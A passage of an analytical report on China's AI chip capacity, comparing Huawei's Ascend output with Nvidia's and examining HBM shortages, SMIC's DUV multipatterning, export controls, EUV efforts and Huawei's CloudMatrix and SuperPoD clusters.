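Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, mostly B300s and Rubins, or 23 million H100-equivalents. The two disadvantages multiply:

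number of chips: 5.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.9

power per chip: (23 ÷ 5.9) ÷ (0.88 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.6

total computing power: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly supply China, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But the conclusion hardly depends on it. Huawei's output would be about 3.1% of Nvidia's without any smuggled memory in either year, and about 4.5% with twice the estimated amount. Epoch AI's range goes no higher than 6%. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. This supports the estimate but is only partly independent of it, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

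Rated computing power probably overstates Huawei's position, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less out of each chip. Nvidia's total is also an imperfect measure of American computing power, because some Nvidia chips go to other countries and American companies also use accelerators from other designers, such as Google.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches deep vertical holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals between the layers. It then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into dies and bonds eight or twelve of them into a stack. The thin dies crack and warp, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack.

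CXMT was still struggling in mid-2026 to make eight-layer stacks reliably, according to Wang, Xie and Patel's SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026). They estimate that about 35% of its HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks built from working dies succeed, for an overall yield of about 25%. Twelve-layer stacks are harder to make. If all the stacking losses came from adding layers, only 59% of them would succeed at the same loss rate per layer. This difficulty would explain why Epoch AI expects the 2026 version of Huawei's 950DT to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144. Both versions have four stacks, but the 96-gigabyte version needs only eight layers in each.

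CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and sells at a higher margin during the current global shortage. The company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, earned almost entirely on ordinary memory. Its prospectus for a stock-market listing does not mention HBM.

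Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be a fifth of its capacity that year. They assume that the Chinese government, whose investment funds own a large part of CXMT, will push it to put AI ahead of profit.

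Epoch AI uses these wafer figures in its model but assumes that each rate is reached only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator. Without these two adjustments, the estimate of 950DTs with Chinese memory would be four times as high, at almost a million, and Huawei's total would be about 5% of Nvidia's. Those figures are too high because chips do take months to make, but a faster start at CXMT would raise Huawei's output more than a doubling of smuggling would.

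Huawei has designed its own memory for the 950, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Xu described both as HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is, partly because a purported picture of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the logic dies. Wang and colleagues expect custom HBM from Huawei and CXMT to make up for China's disadvantage in bandwidth, because it doesn't have to follow the slower industry standard. A better design would make each chip more useful, especially for decode, but CXMT would still have to produce the wafers and stack them.

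### Foreign parts and a forecast from 2025

Huawei's 910C relied on foreign components. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Samsung had sold China 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly, shipping seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the date they took effect.

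Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon have ample capacity to make Huawei's logic dies, and that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would then limit production. They expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They forecast that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, and that without more foreign memory Huawei would not make even one million Ascend chips. They saw the US-China trade talks as evidence that memory was the constraint, because Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

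Patel and colleagues appear to have been right about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to theirs, though it uses SemiAnalysis' newer wafer data and so is not an independent check. They were wrong about the total number of chips, which rose from about 800,000 in 2025 to 1.5 million instead of falling. The stockpile of foreign HBM lasted longer than they expected, and Huawei built half of its 2026 chips without HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei made it useful by reserving those chips mainly for prefill, where bandwidth matters least.

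The chips that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 come to about 580,000 H100-equivalents, if each of Huawei's older 910Bs is counted as half a 910C. The total computing power for 2026 is about 50% higher, although the number of units almost doubles.

### Shortages and prices in autumn 2026

Chinese customers had bought up the supply of 910Cs by late August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). At its annual conference on 17 September, Huawei acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It was limiting shipments abroad because it could not fully supply customers at home (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*, 2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times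 (*Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times put the increase at 60%. The 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 110,000, and the 950PR from about 60,000 to over 80,000, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) reported that some Chinese chip companies were buying HBM on grey markets at several times the price foreign buyers pay.

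Memory is scarce worldwide, so the export controls are not the only cause of the price increases. The price of Huawei's 950PR rose by a third even though the chip probably contains no HBM. But the controls leave Chinese buyers with fewer suppliers during the shortage.

The price increases also weaken the argument that Ascends are good value. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000 and the B300 $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offered the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At $37,255, the 950DT offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and less than a sixth as much arithmetic. But Chinese companies cannot freely buy a B300 at the American price, so many will buy the 950DT anyway.

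### Cambricon, T-Head and other rivals

Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese-designed AI computing power at about 80%. If that holds for 2026, Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Cambricon, a Beijing company, is probably Huawei's strongest competitor. Its new chip, the 690, has two logic dies and 196 gigabytes of HBM, according to analysts at the Chinese broker Guohai Securities. They say it performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 70% of the H100's speed. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported that Cambricon raised its indicated price by 20% to 30% over the summer, but the company told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no increase.

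A smaller company, Iluvatar CoreX, expected in June to deliver at least 50,000 chips this year to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, mainly for inference. By September the order had doubled to 100,000. Iluvatar has published benchmark results in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026). Iluvatar selected these results, so they don't establish that the chip is better overall. According to DIGITIMES, Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, are both trying to compete through whole systems instead of single chips.

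These companies compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others expand. The remaining quarter in 2026 would be enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the smaller 950DT. Since Iluvatar alone is promising ByteDance more chips than that, the rivals must also be using stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or cheaper kinds of memory. More Chinese chip designers will therefore add little to China's total output until its memory factories expand.

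### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI excludes the stockpile, smuggling and chips without HBM from its long-range projections, to show the production Huawei could sustain with Chinese HBM alone. It then adds two cases much more favourable to Huawei.

| Case | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
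| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The gap is mostly due to memory in 2026, but less so by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, because CXMT uses more wafers for HBM and wastes fewer. But Nvidia's chips also improve, so their advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to about nine times. The total gap therefore only halves, from about 200 times to 100.

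The smuggling case is deliberately extreme. Epoch AI considers smuggling that much memory implausible, and the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at the low price of $15 per gigabyte. The calculation shows that Huawei's weaker chips would keep it far behind even if memory were plentiful.

The 2030 case assumes that Chinese companies start two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI cites an estimate that puts Chinese capacity at 1.4 million wafers. The case also depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, which Huawei plans for 2029 but has not given specifications for. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's actual share would be lower than 12% to 18%.

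### The case for faster growth

Patel and colleagues made the highest estimate of what Huawei could produce in the short term. They calculated that it could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM and all of China's advanced logic capacity. That would be about four million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. This is an upper bound, but it suggests how much Huawei might gain if the HBM controls were relaxed.

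Charlie Chan, an analyst at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, argues that "the effective gap is narrowing" because Huawei is improving its packaging, networks and software, according to The Straits Times. His claim is about how much useful work the chips do, which their rated power doesn't show. But even if Huawei's customers used twice as large a share of their chips' rated speed as Nvidia's customers do, Huawei's 2026 output would provide less than 8% as much useful computing power as Nvidia's. Morgan Stanley also thinks the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. That would buy about 2.6 million 950DTs at September's price, but it is a forecast of demand, and Huawei already can't meet the demand it has.

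Other optimistic reports concern Huawei's share of sales within China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu's claim that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips there, and DIGITIMES reported in October that Nvidia's lead in the Chinese market had shrunk by 80%. Huawei can gain market share because the controls and Chinese policy keep Nvidia out, so these figures do not show that China has more computing power. DeepSeek's reported plan to train its V5 model on Ascend 950s in 2027 would be better evidence of progress, at least in quality. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips.

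A stronger reason to expect Huawei to exceed Epoch AI's 1% in 2028 is that the baseline excludes chips without HBM, which account for 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company would keep making them. But in September, Huawei split the 960 into DT and PR versions, as it had the 950. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, uses cheaper memory, Huawei could expand production without waiting for CXMT's HBM. Making three million 960PRs in 2028, four times the number of 950PRs planned for 2026, would add about three million H100-equivalents and raise Huawei's share to about 4%. If each chip still had two logic dies, Huawei would need six million more of them, and SMIC's capacity might become the limit.

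## Can SMIC make more advanced chips without EUV machines?

SMIC has made its chips denser without EUV machines and can probably do so once or twice more, but it is unlikely to catch up with TSMC that way. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. N3P, which TSMC uses to make Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

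### How repeated exposures print finer lines

To print one layer of a circuit, a chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist and projects the image of a patterned mask onto it. A developing fluid washes away part of the film, and the remaining film protects the material underneath while the chipmaker etches the uncovered areas. An advanced chip needs dozens of these layers, each aligned with the one below to within a few nanometres.

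The wavelength of the light limits the pitch, which is the distance from one line to the next:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The value of k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners because they keep water between the lens and the wafer, use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nanometres in theory and 80 nanometres in practice. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the theoretical limit to about 20 nanometres at the usual aperture of 0.33.

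*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of a dismantled Huawei phone chip, reports that the tightest wires in N+3 have a pitch of only 32.5 nanometres. SMIC reaches that pitch by multipatterning. In double patterning, it prints lines at a pitch DUV can achieve, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away except on the sides of the lines. Removing the original lines leaves two thin walls in place of each one, at half the pitch. Repeating the coating and etching turns each original line into four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes N+3's fins, the ridges of silicon that carry current through the transistors, by printing lines 128 nanometres apart and quadrupling them to get fins 32 nanometres apart.

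Every extra round of patterning takes time and can introduce more defects. SMIC also needs additional masks to cut the lines where the circuit requires gaps, and each mask must line up with the earlier ones. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that errors in edge position become more serious as a chipmaker pushes multi-patterning further. A wire a few nanometres out of place may touch its neighbour or miss its contact.

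### From N+2 to N+5

SMIC's N+2 process appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone chip in late 2023, and N+3 followed in the Kirin 9030 two years later. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3's density and estimated what two further steps might achieve. The N+2 figure below is calculated from their cell dimensions, assuming the layout inside the cells did not change.

| Process | Chip | Million transistors per mm² |
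|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000s | about 93 |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | probably Ascend 970 | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | unknown | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin | 224 |

SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than N6, an older TSMC process that uses EUV. Analysts disagree about how SMIC achieved this density. The teardown company TechInsights saw little change in transistor spacing, according to Wccftech, while Ahmad and Wagner found the gates 9.5% closer together than in N+2. Both analyses describe N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology.

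For N+4, Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC to remove one of the five wiring tracks in each cell and shorten the cell from 228 to 198 nanometres. At least one more layer of wiring would then need quadruple patterning. For N+5, SMIC could move the power connections to the back of the wafer, which would require thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but they expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, with less room for error.

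Density is also a poor guide to power use. One of Apple's low-power phone cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design, but Apple also uses a better manufacturing process.

A denser process will contribute little to Huawei's plans. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to have four times the computing power of the 950, but N+4 would increase density by only about 20%. If nothing else in the design improved, each chip would need more than three times as much silicon.

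### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The usual starting point for estimating yield is

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that a single defect ruins a die. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so the table shows results for the die sizes of the Ascend 910C and 950 at an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre and at a much better 0.1. It allows for incomplete dies at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer.

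| Die | Whole dies per wafer | Yield at 0.3 | Good dies | Yield at 0.1 | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (910C) | 80 | 14% | 11 | 51% | 41 |
| 400 mm² (950) | 143 | 30% | 43 | 67% | 96 |

At the higher defect density, a wafer provides enough pairs of good dies for about five 910Cs or 21 of the 950s. Each 950 is less powerful than a 910C, but a wafer used for 950s provides about 2.5 times as much total computing power. At a defect density of 0.1, the advantage falls to 1.5 times, so small dies help most while a process is immature.

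The assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre is close to the figure of about 0.26 implied by an Epoch AI example, in which 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. Yields of usable accelerators may be higher than the formula predicts, because designers can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) identifies smaller dies with advanced packaging as the way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

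### How many wafers SMIC can process

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative.

Huawei should need only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity for its newest chips in 2026. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates would require about 2.1 million logic dies. At 43 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process just over 4,000 wafers a month, or 7% of its advanced capacity. If SMIC had twice as many defects, the share would be about 23%. High-bandwidth memory is therefore more likely than SMIC's capacity to limit Huawei's output this year.

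Logic chip production could become the limit if Huawei got around the memory shortage by making three million 960PRs in 2028. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3, like the 950, so doubling each chip's computing power probably means doubling its silicon. SMIC would then need about 23,000 wafers a month for the 960PR alone, 29% of the capacity forecast for 2027.

If SMIC instead used all 80,000 wafers a month for chips like the 950, with unlimited memory and no packaging losses, a year's production would match the computing power of about 10.5 million H100s at 0.3 defects per square centimetre. At 0.1 defects, it would match about 23 million, the same as Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Improving yields could more than double the computing power China produces without any new factories. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028.

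SMIC cannot give all its advanced wafers to Huawei's accelerators. It also makes Huawei's phone processors, whose small dies are easier to produce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing as a more immediate constraint than design for China's AI chip companies. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and that the company was raising prices. Its revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. These figures also cover SMIC's much larger business in older kinds of chip, so they do not show how full the advanced production lines are. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) attributes the unexpectedly strong third quarter to power-management,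 specialty memory and controller chips.

Turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months, so production lines that open in late 2027 will mostly add to chip supply in 2028.

Huawei is building its own factories. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Its toolmaker, SiCarrier, copies foreign machines and has raised $2.8 billion, some of it for factories with Huawei staff. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories might together produce more than SMIC by 2026. This doesn't seem to have happened for advanced chips, since James still described SMIC in August 2026 as China's only 7-nanometre-class foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other companies).

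Hua Hong may provide a second foundry sooner, because SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the company. Ahmad and Wagner say the Chinese government ordered SMIC to license them. Controls aimed at SMIC's factories will be less effective once other companies know how to run SMIC's processes.

### Closing the route through foreign foundries

Huawei has also used TSMC to get around SMIC's limits. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was still unknowingly making Huawei's network switches and data-centre processors in 2025, which would leave SMIC more capacity to make accelerators.

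BIS's foundry rules are meant to stop such orders. If a designer is not on BIS's approved or authorised lists, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The rule of November 2026, which also covers remote access to chips, narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. If the rule works, Huawei will need capacity at SMIC to replace any chips it still gets from abroad.

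### The supply of DUV machines

SMIC's progress depends on machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before export restrictions began. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that ASML could also still sell its NXT:1980 scanner to China, including to some SMIC sites, even though the machine can produce 7-nanometre chips.

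They also described gaps between American and allied controls. Washington often exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to introduce matching ones. Those governments have taken six months or more to do so, or have not acted at all, and Chinese companies have used the delays to order years' worth of equipment. Japan and the Netherlands also lacked matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through another country. Suppliers of vital parts, such as the Swiss vacuum-valve maker VAT Group, could sell freely to Chinese toolmakers.

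China has started to make its own immersion scanners. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group began production in mid-2026, according to a source cited in The Straits Times (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The company reportedly plans to deliver about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT (James, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year. Even if the Chinese machines are delivered, they may not align repeated exposures accurately enough for N+3. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners need (James, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, 2026).

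The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and the servicing of machines already installed at SMIC, Huawei and other companies (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The servicing ban could hurt SMIC more in the short term than the sales ban, because it would affect the scanners that already make China's advanced chips, and multipatterning leaves little tolerance for a machine that drifts out of adjustment. Salvaged and second-hand parts could reduce the effect.

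### China's EUV programme

An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma emits EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine must focus it with extremely smooth mirrors, which take months to make. ASML is the only company that has sold EUV machines, and it has delivered none to customers in China.

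A government team in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from old ASML equipment and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made any working chips when Reuters published the report. James still described it that way in August 2026.

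The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The main unsolved problem is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. Mass production could come much later than the first working chip. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers first sold chips made with EUV 18 years later, in 2019. At the same pace, China would start selling chips made with its own EUV machines in 2043.

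China should be faster, because its engineers know that the technology works and can study finished machines. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the task was technically feasible and that only the timing was in doubt. But besides copying the design, China needs a supply chain that can make the parts reliably. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

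The main public news since then concerns the light source. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The company expects mass production in three to five years but has not yet solved problems with power and long-term stability. ASML's sources produced about 250 watts when chipmakers began mass production with them. Exposure time is roughly inversely proportional to power, so a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer.

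Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that controls are futile, and Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. These motives are a good reason to discount Langdao Silex's schedule, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, because the government tried to keep it secret.

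### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei's long-term alternative is LogicFolding, which splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face. The dies are joined by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads on one directly to pads on the other. Signals can then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long path across one die, which saves time and energy. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use LogicFolding, the 2026 Kirin, has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint area than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed.

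An accelerator is much harder to fold. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts but an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat from the inner layers has to escape through the stack. Yield is also a problem if Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them. With 400 mm² dies at a 30% yield, only 9% of pairs would have two good dies. Testing the dies first and bonding them individually would avoid most of that loss, but it is slower. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until the 990, in 2030.

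Huawei says stacking will give its chips the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner convert its target to 295 million transistors per square millimetre on the scale they use for ordinary chips. By the same method, AMD's MI450X, which stacks TSMC dies, reaches about 460 million in 2026. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates more than 500 million for Feynman, compared with about 137 million for Huawei's Ascend chip that year without stacked logic.

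Folding also doesn't relieve a shortage of wafers. A two-layer chip uses about twice as much silicon as a single-layer chip with the same footprint, so LogicFolding can improve each Ascend chip but cannot double the number of transistors SMIC produces.

China can at least buy much of the equipment. US controls do not cover wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group or the machines from the Dutch company Besi that bond individual dies. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half, according to Epoch AI. The controls do cover tools that fill the vertical connections through a die with metal, and some of the tools that etch the holes for them. Huawei's density target for 2031 may require a third layer, which would need more of these connections.

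## Can larger clusters, electricity and money make up for weaker chips?

Huawei can connect enough of its weaker chips to outperform an Nvidia rack, and China has more than enough electricity to run them. But larger clusters need more chips, and China is short of them. Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would use about 0.2% of China's electricity and cost about $28 billion at September prices, so neither power nor money is the main limit for now.

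### Connecting weak chips into one machine

A frontier model is too large for one AI chip, so developers split it across many. Often each chip does part of the arithmetic for every layer, and the chips must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Scale-up means joining chips into groups with links fast enough for this constant exchange. A slower network, called scale-out, connects the groups and carries less frequent traffic.

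Each chip in Nvidia's NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71 chips in the rack but only 100 to chips outside it, according to Epoch AI. Each chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 sends 400 gigabytes per second, but it can send at that speed to any of 383 other chips.

The larger group of chips suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. When the experts are spread over more chips, each chip holds and runs fewer of them, which partly makes up for its lower speed.

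The table compares CloudMatrix with the Blackwell version of Nvidia's rack, the GB200 NVL72. The totals are TechPowerUp's specifications for each chip multiplied by the number of chips. The power ratio comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 × 10¹⁵ | 180 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 |
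| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power drawn (Nvidia = 1) | 4.1 | 1 | 4.1 |

Huawei's system does more work in total but uses much more energy for each operation:

relative energy per operation = 4.1 ÷ (300 ÷ 180) ≈ 2.5

*Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware) puts this ratio at 2.3, which implies that CloudMatrix draws about 3.8 times as much power as the Nvidia rack.

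The network uses some of the extra power. Copper cables cannot carry the network's fast signals far, so Huawei links its 16 racks with optical fibre and needs 6,912 transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to Patel and colleagues. Nvidia could do without this system because its chips were powerful enough to communicate mostly within one rack.

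### The SuperPoDs that shrank

In September 2025, Huawei announced two much larger systems, called SuperPoDs, and said each would work as a single logical machine. The Atlas 950 would connect 8,192 chips in 128 racks covering 1,000 square metres, and the Atlas 960 would connect 15,488 chips, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Huawei has since presented smaller versions of both. The speeds below are in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. The planned speed of the Atlas 950 is calculated from the rating of its chips.

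| System | Planned in September 2025 | Presented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips, about 8 exaflops | 1,024 chips, 1 exaflops |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips, 30 exaflops | 4,096 chips, 8 exaflops |

Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026), in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, report the 1,024-chip figure, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports the 4,096-chip figure. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents 4,096 chips as an increase from the previous generation's 1,024 and does not mention the earlier plans. Four days after the launch, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still referred to Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips. Huawei may intend to join several of the smaller systems, but the largest single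 machine it has presented has 74% fewer chips than planned. In 2027 it will offer the computing power per machine that it had promised for late 2026.

Experts blamed the cut on limited production and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). This can only partly explain the cut, because 16,000 chips need the same amount of memory whether Huawei sells them as one machine or four. But a shortage does make large machines harder to sell when many customers are waiting. The 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would fill only 39 machines of 8,192 chips each.

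Engineering problems could explain the cut equally well. In the original Atlas 950 design, 64 chips form a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Data moving between pods shares that last layer with other traffic. Huawei advertises how much data each chip can send into the network but does not publish how much can get from one half of the machine to the other. The version shown in July was the size of a single pod, so it could do without the last layer. Epoch AI also points out that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks.

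The 4,096-chip machine uses near-package optics, a new kind of optical link that converts signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. Huawei says 5,500 of these units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

Huawei has had more success with its older, 384-chip system. It had deployed more than 300 of them by September 2025, according to CGTN (2025), and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode. If all are full, they contain about 384,000 chips, equivalent to 300,000 H100s.

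Huawei also plans to combine SuperPoDs into "SuperClusters" of 500,000 and then a million chips. Xu said the first would have 1.3 times the computing power of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. Half a million Ascend 950s would take nearly half of Huawei's estimated 2026 production of that chip. They would equal about 255,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025.

### From rated speed to useful work

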